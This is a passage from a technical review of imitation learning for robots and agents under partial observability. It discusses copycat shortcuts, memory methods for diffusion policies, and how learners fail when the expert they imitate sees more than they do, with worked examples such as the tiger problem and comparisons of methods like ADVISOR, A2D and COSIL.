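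Chuang and colleagues also tested whether the policy was using the shortcut. They selected moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced every earlier frame with a copy of the current one. This made the car look stationary without changing the view ahead. The policy switched to stopping in 41% of cases, although nothing in the scene required it.

Their remedy trains a memory network to predict the change in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, instead of the action. A network that just repeats the previous action would always predict zero change and miss every start and stop. A second network combines this memory with the current frame to choose the action. The resulting policy switched to stopping in 16% of the test cases and completed 78 runs.

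### Newer policies have a different problem

Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and refine them in several steps into a sequence of actions. This lets them represent several different ways of doing a task, while an older regression policy outputs a single best guess. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared how strongly each kind depends on past actions. Their measure is

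ratio = error in predicting the expert's actions / error in predicting the policy's actions

where a small network makes both predictions from past actions alone. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. The regression policies scored above 1, while the diffusion policies scored roughly 10 to 100 times below the expert's level.

Torne and colleagues' remedy is past-token prediction, which trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones. The policy must infer the past actions from the observations, and the recordings already contain the correct answers. The table gives success rates in simulation, and "short" means the current and previous frames.

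| Task | Regression, short | Regression, long | Diffusion, short | Diffusion, long | Diffusion, long, with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 64% | 31% | 67% | 59% | 62% |
| Square | 19% | 78% | 79% | 17% | 89% |
| Tool hang | 14% | 40% | 51% | 0% | 75% |
| Transport | 48% | 51% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 43% | 100% | 28% | 20% | 98% |
| Long-horizon square | 0% | 89% | 12% | 3% | 93% |

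The regression policies were the copycats by this measure, but a longer history helped them on five of the six tasks. It hurt the diffusion policies on all six. Copying the previous action therefore can't be the general reason why more history makes a policy worse.

It is less clear that underusing past actions is the reason. A robot that fumbles or jitters also behaves unpredictably, so a low ratio could be a result of failure rather than its cause. The remedy is better evidence, because success and the ratio both rose as the policy had to predict more past actions. Adding the past actions to the input did not help, so it seems that the diffusion policies already had access to the information but their training did not make them use it.

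While it acts, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. On three difficult tasks, considering five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5%. On four real-robot tasks, policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for short-history policies. Plain long-history policies almost never succeeded on three of the four.

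This remedy is nearly the opposite of the adversary, which removes information about past actions. Each can help in the right setting, so an engineer can't assume that a policy should depend either less or more on its recent actions.

### Too few kinds of history

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested diffusion policies on tasks that require memory. In simulation, a robot had to do one of the following:

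- put exactly two lemons into a bowl, where they become invisible, and then press a button
- enter the password 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode
- enter a given four-digit password that contains a repeated digit

Remembering the last digit is not enough for the second task, because a 1 can come before another 1, a 2 or a 3. Policies given plain history did moderately well in these tasks, but much worse than an oracle policy that received the true progress, such as the number of buttons pressed.

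Action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions at once, was one reason plain history did not fail completely. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared chunks of 10 and 50 actions on the fixed password. On expert recordings, a classifier could predict the number of buttons pressed from either policy's features. On the policies' own attempts, its error grew 7.2-fold with short chunks and 2.9-fold with long ones. The short-chunk policy also performed much worse, while chunk length made little difference to the oracle. Longer chunks may help because repeating the last action is a good guess for the next instant but a poor one further ahead.

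A robot that carries out a long chunk of actions without looking is slow to react to surprises. But a policy trained to predict 50 actions at a time that carried out only 10 before looking again still did much better than one trained to predict 10. Most of the benefit of long chunks therefore seems to come from what the policy learns during training.

The researchers then trained the network's image encoder, while the network learned to imitate, to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which is what the policy needs to remember. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own attempts. Guessing among the seven possible counts would give about 14%. The success score, here the share of digits entered correctly, fell from 56% to 19%.

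Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the recordings contained too few kinds of history. Demonstrators rarely make the learner's mistakes, and the number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with their length. An encoder can therefore learn to infer the count from cues that work in smooth demonstrations but fail after a missed press. The researchers did not identify those cues.

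Training on the true state worked for Believer and the ANYmal controller, both of which trained on the learner's own experience. The password encoder learned only from expert recordings, so the result does not show that training on the true state is generally a bad idea.

DAgger could supply the missing histories, but it needs an expert to label them. Sobol Mark and colleagues' method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), instead changes the policy's input. The policy receives the current observation and a few keyframes, which are images from important moments such as the opening of a drawer. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, looks for these moments once a second. If a robot misses the sugar twice before getting a spoonful into the coffee, the keyframes leave out the failed attempts, so its input looks much like that of a robot that succeeded immediately.

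They tested BPP on a real two-armed robot:

| Task | Current observation | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap two mugs at a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack three pieces (share completed) | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

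On two tasks, policies given plain history did worse than policies given no history. The robot sometimes opened an empty gripper over the bowl, as though it were replaying a demonstration. Past-token prediction helped most where past movements revealed the stage of the task. It did not help with the drawers, where the arm pulls away the same way whether it found nothing or failed a grasp.

The samples are small. The 33% success rate on the drawers is 6 successes in 18 trials, and BPP and past-token prediction each completed the whole puzzle task in only 2 of 18 trials. BPP can also create false memories. The vision-language model sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a handful, and the robot then pressed the button too early. The model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, which caused errors when the robot needed a memory sooner.

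### Other memories for robots

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models only during training. They mark the image patches that matter for the task, and a smaller network learns to compress the history into a vector from which a decoder can reconstruct those patches. Across three simulated tasks and one real task, policies with this memory succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the researchers' own version of keyframe selection. Planning the next actions took 49 milliseconds instead of about 200.

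Dashora and colleagues also separated memory failures from control failures, in which the robot remembered correctly but moved imprecisely. When a robot had to find the balance point of a bar, every failure with keyframes or plain history was a control failure. Without history, 88% of failures were memory failures. Extra frames can therefore interfere with precise movement even when the policy draws the right conclusion from them. Keyframe policies also became brittle when the frames in training always came from exactly the right moments. Moderate random shifts in the timing improved the policies.

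A different approach keeps the full history and retrieves a few relevant moments at each step. In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) train a policy to do this and to answer questions about what has happened, such as where an object was. Average success in simulation was 41%, compared with 31% without the questions and 22% for a standard transformer. On five real tasks, some of which required memories up to eight minutes old, the policy averaged 55% and the standard transformer 36%. Extra training about the past helped here, unlike in the password task. This may be because the questions covered many kinds of facts or because the policy retrieved only a few moments, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

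*Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that stores a list of relevant objects with their appearance and position. When an object leaves the camera's view, the robot remembers where the object was last seen. Removing the positions from memory had little effect on the first stage of simulated household tasks but sharply reduced success in later stages. The memory is easy to inspect, but it assumes that unseen objects stay where they were. A belief state could include some probability that someone has moved an object, while the scene graph stores only one position for it.

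### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The frozen-frame test is strong evidence that some policies use a shortcut based on apparent motion. The diffusion results show that history can also hurt policies in ways other than leading them to copy past actions. Training the encoder to extract the right fact made performance on the password task much worse, when it should have helped if the problem were simply that policies underuse their history.

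Missing coverage explains that result better, and it is compatible with a shortcut, because a shortcut survives training when the data contain too few cases in which it fails. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this on the mug task with up to 900 demonstrations. More data initially made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough data it caught up with BPP. In a toy navigation task, however, Dashora and colleagues found that success fell as the task required longer memory, and that it seemed to level off even as they added demonstrations. More recordings of the same smooth behaviour may not provide the missing histories. Neither study ran the more direct test, which would hold the number of demonstrations fixed and vary how many mistakes and recoveries they contain.

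*MOON* (2026) separates the effect of what a history contains from the effect of having one. The researchers paused four navigation policies in a simulator just after they strayed more than two metres from the instructed route. Each policy then continued twice from the same position, once with its history and once without. Across 915 such cases, erasing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. For policies still on the route, erasing the history lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%.

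Much of the harm came from the presence and length of the history, whatever it showed. At least ten steps after the deviation, erasing the entire history raised the policies' success from 13.1% to 26.3%, while removing only the images from the wrong path raised it to 16.3%. Replacing the history with one from another building did almost as much harm as keeping the real one, and replacing it with pure noise did more than half as much.

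The effect on behaviour resembled the old inertia problem. After a forward step off the route, an expert would continue without turning in only 2% of cases, but the policies did so in 48% with their history and 11% without it. The researchers therefore trained a detector to erase the history when the robot seemed lost, and a recovery policy that then took over. Together these raised success on two benchmarks by 5.2 and 6.0 points, whereas erasing the history at random moments lowered it. But erasing the history does not determine where the robot should go. Even a perfect choice between keeping and erasing it would have left 65% of the robots that had strayed unable to finish their route.

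## What goes wrong when the expert sees more than the learner?

A learner can avoid latching and shortcuts, hold the correct belief at every step, and still act badly because its expert knew more than it does. On-policy training does not solve this, because the expert's labels are suitable only for an agent that sees what the expert sees.

### The best copy is an average

Suppose the learner has history h and belief b, and the expert acts on the latent state s. Across many occasions with the same history, the expert's action varies with the state. The learner's expected loss on these occasions is

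−Σₛ b(s) Σₐ π_E(a | s) ln π(a | h)

The learner's policy π does not depend on s, so the sum over states affects only the expert's part. Write π̄ for the expert's policy averaged over the belief:

π̄(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_E(a | s)

The loss then equals the entropy of π̄ plus KL(π̄ ‖ π). The learner can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when π = π̄. The policy that minimizes the loss therefore takes each action as often as the expert would, averaged over the states consistent with the learner's observations. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this policy averaging, and it is the source of the imitation gap. More data or a larger network brings the learner closer to π̄, even if π̄ is a bad policy.

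In the expert's recordings, the weights b(s) include the extra factor that causes latching. On-policy training supplies the correct weights, which the rest of this section assumes.

An agent that follows π̄ behaves as if it drew one state at random from its belief and treated that state as the truth. This can be dangerous even when the belief is accurate. Suppose a shape in the road is a person with probability 5% and a shadow otherwise. The expert can tell which it is and brakes only for a person. The learner can't tell, so it brakes 5% of the time, which means it drives on 95% of the time when the shape is a person. If the penalty is 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for hitting someone, the learner's average penalty is about 48. Braking every time would bring the average below 1. The expert's actions show which choice is best in each state, but not how much worse the other choice would be.

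When actions are continuous and the loss is squared error, the learner minimizes its error by copying the expert's average action, which may be one the expert would never take. Suppose a van blocks the lane and hides a cyclist on one side from the learner. The expert sees the cyclist and swerves to the other side. If the cyclist is equally likely to be on either side given what the learner observes, "swerve left" and "swerve right" average to driving straight into the van. A diffusion policy can represent both swerves, but it would pick one at random and steer towards the cyclist half the time.

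Neither learner would slow down to look, although that would be sensible. If the expert takes an action in none of the states the learner considers possible, π̄ gives that action probability zero. Because the expert already knows what the learner would need to find out, it never demonstrates looking for that information or acting cautiously without it.

Cai, Liu and colleagues prove in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that a learner imitating a better-informed expert can fall short of the best policy for its observations, even with unlimited data. Their example has two states, two observations, two actions and only one decision, so the learner cannot act to gather information. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall can come arbitrarily close to (1 − γ)/4, whatever policy collects the data. γ measures how well observations separate the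 states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For a sensor that is right 85% of the time, like the hearing in the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 and the shortfall approaches 0.075.

### What the tiger expert never shows

An expert that can see through the doors opens the right one immediately and earns +10. Its clone has no information at the start of an episode, so it opens a door at random and earns −45 on average. A learner that listens until one side leads by two growls earns about +4. Two successive growls agree with probability 0.745 and otherwise cancel out, so this learner listens about 2.7 times on average (2/0.745).

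| Policy | Average number of listens | Meets the tiger | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged expert | 0 | 0% | +10 |
| Clone of the privileged expert | 0 | 50% | −45 |
| Open after one growl | 1 | 15% | −7.5 |
| Wait for a lead of two | 2.7 | 3% | +4.0 |
| Wait for a lead of three | 4.2 | 0.5% | +5.2 |

Kaelbling and colleagues found the rule of two for an agent that plays indefinitely and discounts later rewards. Waiting for a lead of three is better when each episode ends at a door and rewards are not discounted. The clone earns 55 less than its expert. Only about 5 of that is due to missing information, because a learner with the same hearing as the clone could earn +5.2. The other 50 comes from copying an expert that had no need to listen.

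Forcing the learner to listen would only partly fix the copied policy. Suppose the learner can't open a door until one side leads by two observations. It then assigns a 97% probability to the tiger being on one side, and the averaged policy opens the door that looks safe 97% of the time and the other door 3% of the time. It meets the tiger in about 6% of episodes, twice as often as an agent that always opens the door that looks safe.

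### Poisoned doors, lighthouses and lava

Weihs and colleagues built several tasks to study this failure. In Poisoned Doors, the agent chooses among four doors. The first is locked with a fixed ten-digit code and gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked; one gives +2 and two give −2, and these rewards are reshuffled every episode. An agent can learn the code by trial and error and then earn 1 every time. The expert knows where the +2 is and opens that door, so it never demonstrates the code. An agent that imitates the expert as closely as it can doesn't know where the +2 is, so it picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average.

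In their lighthouse task, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a few cells. The sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. An agent that imitates the expert can't tell which direction the goal is in, so it steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 cells away and the agent sees one cell ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with 9 for an agent that picks a direction and keeps to it.

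Weihs and colleagues also varied how much the expert could see in a two-dimensional version of the task. They cloned each expert 25 times and tested every copy on 200 episodes. Copies were nearly optimal when the expert saw exactly as far as the learner, because that expert had to search too. When the expert saw even slightly farther, the copies were much slower. The experiment shows that the difference in information can cause the failure by itself, although the widest views did not always produce the worst copies.

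In the most safety-relevant tasks, the agent crosses a dark grid containing rivers of lava, and stepping into lava ends the episode. One action switches on the light. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* explains in its appendix that the learner gets no cue to try the switch, because the expert knows the whole map and follows the shortest path whether or not the light is on. The table gives average rewards. The maximum reward on the grids is 1, and an agent that doesn't know where the +2 is in Poisoned Doors can also average at most 1.

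| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Both, in fixed combinations | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava, lit | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, dark, light stays on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava, dark, light lasts one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Walls instead of lava, dark, light stays on | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Imitation worked well on the lit lava grid but scored 0 on the dark one, even though the dark grid was smaller. When the obstacles are walls, an agent can wander in the dark and sometimes reach the goal. The scores measure reward rather than deaths in lava, but according to the appendix, an agent moving randomly in the dark lava grid will very probably end up in lava.

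ADVISOR, the researchers' own method, keeps the privileged expert but imitates it selectively. A second, auxiliary policy learns by pure imitation, and its errors show where the learner can't reproduce the expert. The main policy's loss in each state is

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss, with w = exp(−αd)

where d is the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, and α is a constant. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, w is simply the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action, raised to the power α. With α = 4, the weight on imitation at the start of the tiger problem is 0.5⁴, or 0.06, so the learner relies almost entirely on rewards. When the belief has reached 97% and is right, the weight is 0.88.

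The method needs a reward and practice in the environment, including practice that ends in failure. The weight reflects how predictable the expert is, not how harmful an error would be. In the braking example, the method would strongly encourage the learner to drive on whenever the shape was a shadow, and only the reward could teach it to brake anyway.

The same pattern appears in more realistic simulated homes. When the agent received the coordinates of its goal, imitation of a shortest-path expert succeeded in 76.7% of episodes and reinforcement learning in 79.0%. When it had to search for a kind of object, imitation succeeded in 13.6% and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. The expert doesn't search because it knows where the object is, which would explain the larger difference, but the two tasks also used different simulators and amounts of training.

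### When is matching the expert impossible?

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, gives an exact condition for a single decision. Its example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. A driver chooses an acceleration, X, after looking at the positions and speeds of the cars, Z, and the tail light of the car in front, L. The drone records X and Z but can't capture L.

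In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1. The light depends on Z and on a fair coin flip U that the drone doesn't see. The reward is 1 if X differs from U and 0 otherwise. The driver can infer U from the light and always earns 1. The recordings of Z contain no information about U, so every policy based on Z, including the clone, earns 0.5 on average. The clone's whole loss therefore comes from the missing information rather than from copying.

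The general condition uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The expert's performance is called imitable if the recordings and the diagram are enough to find a policy that is sure to produce the expert's distribution of rewards. The test is to remove every arrow that leaves the action, then look for a set of variables visible to the learner that blocks every remaining connection between action and reward. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert by cloning from that set alone. If none exists, no method can guarantee a match in every environment that fits the diagram.

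In the traffic example, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward, and the learner can't block that connection. If the light affected only the action, cloning from Z would work, because hidden information is harmless when it affects the outcome only through the expert's actions. The condition is also a worst case over environments, and the researchers show that the recorded data sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone does not. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to sequences of decisions and proves that the extended condition is also exact. In one of its examples, the learner has video of the traffic but can't hear the car horns.

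An engineer could use these conditions to rule out a dataset before training, provided the diagram is correct. But the conditions concern matching the expert, which is harder than acting well. In the tiger problem, no learner can match the expert's +10, but one that listens comes within 5 points of it.

### Copying values instead of actions

An expert in a simulator can supply more than its chosen action. It can also estimate the total future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and then continuing as the expert would. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, train a learner to predict these values from its history. They prove that this is equivalent to averaging the values over the belief and taking the action with the highest average:

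a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This has the same form as QMDP, a POMDP approximation from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). QMDP scores each action as if the agent will see the true state from the next step on.

Averaging the expert's values instead of its actions accounts for how bad each mistake would be. In the braking example, driving on has an average cost of 50 and braking an average cost of 0.95, so the learner brakes. In the tiger problem, opening a door at the start has a value of −45, while listening has a value of −1 + 10 = 9, because the expert would open the correct door immediately afterwards. The learner therefore listens until the expected reward from opening a door exceeds 9. This happens when one side leads by three growls, which is the best rule in the table above.

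However, the learner listens only because listening is a low-penalty way to wait. It acts as if the answer will be revealed at the next step whatever it does, so it places no value on the information it gets from listening. Suppose the learner can also stand still, which carries a penalty of 0.5 and reveals nothing. Standing still has a value of 9.5, so the learner chooses it over listening and stands still forever. A policy of this kind can wait when it is unsure, but it won't accept a larger penalty to get information.

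Choudhury and colleagues applied the method to robots that choose where to take measurements in an unmapped space. The robot is rewarded for seeing more of the space, so an expert that knows the map does demonstrate going to informative places. When travel distance doesn't count against the robot and each new measurement brings diminishing returns, the learner is guaranteed about 63% of the best possible reward, minus its learning errors. In simulation, the learner beat hand-designed rules on most kinds of map, though not on randomly scattered forests. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) extends the approach to POMDPs in general and observes that the learner can make mistakes early in an episode and improves as it gathers information. Early mistakes are acceptable when mapping a room, but not when one could mean opening a door with a tiger behind it.

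### Two kinds of error about the state

Privileged experts also have clear successes, such as the ANYmal robot that climbed the Etzel. Many walking tasks require little deliberate search, because ordinary movement reveals most of the information the robot needs. Song and colleagues studied this kind of setting, where observations reveal most but not all of the latent state, and compared distilling a privileged expert with reinforcement learning on the observations alone.

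Their theory distinguishes two errors. The decodability error at a given step is

E[1 − maxₛ b(s)]

which is the probability that the learner's best guess of the state is wrong, even with its whole history. The belief contraction error is the expected distance between the true belief and the belief an agent would form from only the last L observations and actions. It measures what the agent loses by forgetting everything earlier.

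Suppose a hidden lamp is red or green, and a sensor misreads its colour 15% of the time. If the lamp never changes, a long history of readings identifies the colour almost certainly, so the decodability error falls towards zero, but an agent with a short window remains uncertain. If the lamp's colour is chosen at random at every step, old readings are useless, so a window of one reading loses nothing. The contraction error is then zero, but the decodability error stays at 15%.

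Imitation depends on the decodability error because the expert's action depends on the state. Song and colleagues prove that, if the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, the averaged policy falls short of its expert by at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over the episode. A learner with an imperfect belief also loses up to the sum of its belief errors. Reinforcement learning on a short window depends mainly on the error from leaving out older observations. It looks for the best action given the observations, so it doesn't need to identify the state if a longer history would not help.

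### Fixed and random dynamics

Song and colleagues introduce a simplified model, called the perturbed Block MDP, to calculate both errors. Each latent state has its own set of possible observations, and no two sets overlap. With probability 1 − δ, the agent receives an observation from the correct set, which identifies the state. With probability δ, the observation can be anything, including one from another state's set.

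In this model, the contraction error with S states is at most

2√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

With 100 states and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 for a window of three observations and 0.01 for a window of six. The bound holds whether the state changes predictably or at random, so reinforcement learning can compensate for a noisy sensor by using a longer window, though this takes more computation.

The decodability error depends on the dynamics. If the next state follows with certainty from the current state and action, the learner's uncertainty can't grow when the state changes. New observations tend to reduce it, and the bound on the error shrinks exponentially over the episode. The errors then add up to a small multiple of δ, however long the episode is. Over H steps, a learner with a window of L observations that imitates on-policy with unlimited data falls short of its expert by at most

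O(δ) + 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

where O(δ) stands for a constant times δ. That first term comes mostly from the opening steps, when the learner has seen too little to identify the state.

Random dynamics can make the learner's earlier inferences outdated. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the state is completely random at each step, like the changing lamp. Past observations then give no information about the current state, so memory doesn't help. If the learner misreads the state 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of at least one misreading in 100 steps. Song and colleagues prove that the learner's behaviour must differ from the expert's by an amount that grows in proportion to δH until it levels off at a constant.

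This lower bound shows that the learner can't reproduce the expert's behaviour, but how much reward it loses as a result depends on the task. The guarantee for reinforcement learning compares the learner with the best policy that sees only observations, not with the expert. In the completely random case, the learner can easily match that policy because each step is a separate small problem. All these results are theorems about a stylised model with a finite number of states and independent sensor errors, so they don't cover a camera that a robot's own arm blocks for several seconds.

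### Walker, dog and humanoid

The experiments used images to train a simulated two-legged walker to run, and a simulated dog and humanoid to walk. The expert received the latent state, while most learners received the last three images. Song and colleagues first tested how well a network could predict the state from up to five images. Its predictions still had errors, which were largest at the start of an episode. Joint angles were easy to predict, but the network did little better than guessing the average for some joints' rotation speeds. This suggests that images don't fully reveal the state, although an imperfect network could also explain the errors.

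The simulator's dynamics are deterministic, so the theory favours distillation. DAgger achieved the best return on all three bodies and reached it faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid.

The researchers then made the dynamics random by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to every action, and gave the learners two, three or four images. As predicted, reinforcement learning gained on DAgger as the noise increased and overtook it at the higher levels. Extra images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger, which also matched the predictions.

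The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Song and colleagues estimated the contraction error by comparing beliefs based on two to five images with beliefs based on ten. The estimate fell only slightly as the number of images grew, and it did not predict performance across bodies. The dog had the highest estimated error, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best return on the dog. The estimate is also rough because it uses learned Gaussian beliefs on the expert's trajectories.

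Another experiment varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps. The researchers divided the lost reward by the episode length and by the average error in predicting the expert's actions, so any remaining growth with length indicates that errors compound. This normalized loss grew strongly with length for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the compounding comes from the missing information and not from a shortage of data. Their suggestion relies on a comparison between two studies, and they say it is unclear whether latching also contributes to the difference between cloning and DAgger.

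### A noisier expert can be easier to copy

Uncertainty about the state does no harm if the expert would do the same thing in every state the learner considers possible. Song and colleagues therefore define the action-prediction error as the probability that the learner's best guess of the expert's action is wrong. This error can replace the decodability error in their bound, and it is never larger than the decodability error if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. An expert whose actions change little between similar states is easier to imitate from partial observations.

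One way to try to train an expert that acts similarly in similar states is to add noise to its actions during training. The noise gives the expert a reason to avoid movements that succeed only when executed exactly. If the safer movements for similar states overlap, the expert may choose nearly the same one in each. This effect is possible but not guaranteed. With too much noise, no movement is reliable, and the best choice may again change sharply between states.

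In the test, the learner's environment had noise of 0.2, and the experts had trained with noise from 0.1 to 0.5. The expert trained at 0.2 suits that environment best, but students earned more reward by copying some of the experts trained with more noise, whose actions were more predictable. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. When the learner's environment had no noise, the expert trained without noise was the best to copy.

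All of these comparisons measured return in simulation, so they don't show whether the students of noisier experts fell less often. Song and colleagues also leave out tasks in which the learner has to seek information. Noise in the expert's movements would not help there, because an expert in the tiger problem that can see through the doors has no reason to listen, even if its movements are noisy.

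## Does it help to change the expert?

A privileged expert normally learns to do its task as well as possible, whether or not a learner could copy it. Besides adding noise to the expert's movements, researchers have tried changing the expert more directly by training it together with the learner, removing information from its input, or covering part of what a human demonstrator sees.

### Training the expert on its learner's reward

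*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a frozen lake. An agent has to cross a grid with a patch of weak ice somewhere in the nine middle squares. Each step has a reward of −2, reaching the goal +20 and stepping on the weak ice −100. The expert knows where the patch is, walks across the lake and earns 10.66 on average. The learner's image doesn't show the patch. A learner that imitates the expert crosses anyway, often falls through, and earns −26.6. Walking around the lake would earn 4.

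Adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D) trains the expert to maximise the expected reward of the learner that imitates it, rather than the expert's own. Imitating an expert policy π_E gives the learner π̄, the average of π_E over the learner's belief. A2D therefore maximises J(π̄), where J is expected reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise J(π_E). In each round, the learner acts, A2D adjusts the expert to raise the learner's expected reward, and the learner imitates the adjusted expert.

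In the earlier braking example, the expert brakes for a person but not for a shadow. The expert's average penalty is 0, and its learner's is about 48. If the expert braked for shadows too, the expert and learner would each have an average penalty of 0.95, all of it from needless stops. A2D would therefore train the expert to brake every time.

In a second grid, which resembles the tiger problem, the agent can take a detour to press a button that reveals the hazard, but the expert doesn't need to. Plain imitation scores −54, while pressing the button first scores 2. On both grids, A2D was the only method tested that reliably and efficiently found the learner's best policy. It needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning does when the agent sees the true state. This is good evidence that a changed expert can teach caution and information gathering, although both problems are tiny.

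### Keeping the expert within reach

Guided policy optimisation, which Li, Xie and Lu (2025) describe in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, repeatedly pulls the expert back to the learner's level. Each round has four steps:

1. The expert acts in the environment, using its privileged information.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the expert a little.
3. The learner imitates the improved expert.
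4. The algorithm resets the expert to the learner's new policy.

Suppose an agent must choose a door without listening. Half the time the left door has a reward of 2 behind it, and otherwise the right door has a reward of 1. The expert knows which door has the reward. Its clone chooses at random and earns 0.75 on average, although always choosing the left door would earn 1.

Now suppose the learner and the expert both start by going left with probability 0.50. One small improvement might raise the expert's probability to 0.60 when the reward is on the left and lower it to 0.45 when the reward is on the right. The first change is larger because the reward on the left is larger. The learner copies the average, 0.525, and the expert restarts from 0.525 in both cases. After many rounds, the learner always goes left. Without the resets, the expert would eventually always choose the side with the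 reward, and the learner's probability of going left would return to 0.50.

With exact updates, each round provably has the same effect on the learner's policy as a standard reinforcement-learning step on the learner's own observations, so the learner gets the benefit of reinforcement learning through imitation, which is easier to train. In practice, the algorithm keeps the expert slightly ahead of the learner instead of resetting it fully, and the better versions also train the learner on rewards.

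On simulated bodies with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, these versions generally did better than the alternatives. Methods with a separately trained expert did well on only two, and their results worsened quickly as the noise increased. The new method also did best on most of 15 memory games. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on a hard recall game, where the learner's memory couldn't hold what the expert knew and the expert got too far ahead of it. All these results are scores or returns.

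A third approach penalises the expert for being hard to copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a known bound on the imitation gap:

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε limits the average KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. The bound is loose. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, it is 283, although the gap can't exceed 200. It does, however, suggest an objective for the expert:

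reward − λ · KL(expert ‖ learner)

The penalty discourages the expert from visiting states where the learner can't predict its actions. A second training term pushes the expert's actions directly towards the learner's. Computing the learner's actions would normally require simulating a camera image at every step, which is slow, so the researchers train a small stand-in network to predict those actions from the expert's input.

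In their maze, a safe path runs through lava, but the learner can't distinguish the path from the lava. The ordinary expert takes the path, and its imitators fail. The penalised expert walks around the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test. On two harder simulated tasks, the expert knew the positions of objects and the learner had a camera:

| Success rate | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | Shared network, expert unchanged | Shared network, expert penalised |
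|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone between pillars | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Opening a drawer with a robot arm | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The penalised drone expert turned its camera towards where it was flying, and the arm kept the drawer handle in view, without a specific reward for either behaviour. But much of the improvement came from letting the expert and the learner share the last part of their network, which doesn't change what the expert demonstrates. On the drone, the penalty added only 0.08, averaged over three training runs. The learner still failed more than half the time, although every expert succeeded in over 98% of flights.

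The objective also differs from A2D's in a way that matters for safety, because it counts disagreement but not the resulting harm. In the braking example with λ = 1, the best expert by this objective would brake for only about 3% of shadows, and its learner's average penalty would fall from 48 to 46. The expert would brake every time only if λ were above about 19.

### Guidance from a fixed expert

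An engineer who can't retrain the expert can still use it as a guide. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, leave the expert as it is and train the learner by reinforcement learning. The learner's reward at each step is

R − α · D(expert, learner)

where D measures how much their actions differ. The weight α rises when the average difference is above a chosen target and falls when it is below. The learner can therefore depart from the expert where it needs to gather information, and follow it elsewhere. The researchers call this method COSIL.

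In one task, a robot faces two identical-looking blocks, only one of which it can move, and has to try them to find out which to pick up. After training in simulation, the physical robot succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 using an off-policy version of ADVISOR, the method that weighs imitation against reward in each state. The researchers expect the two methods to perform similarly in a larger sample.

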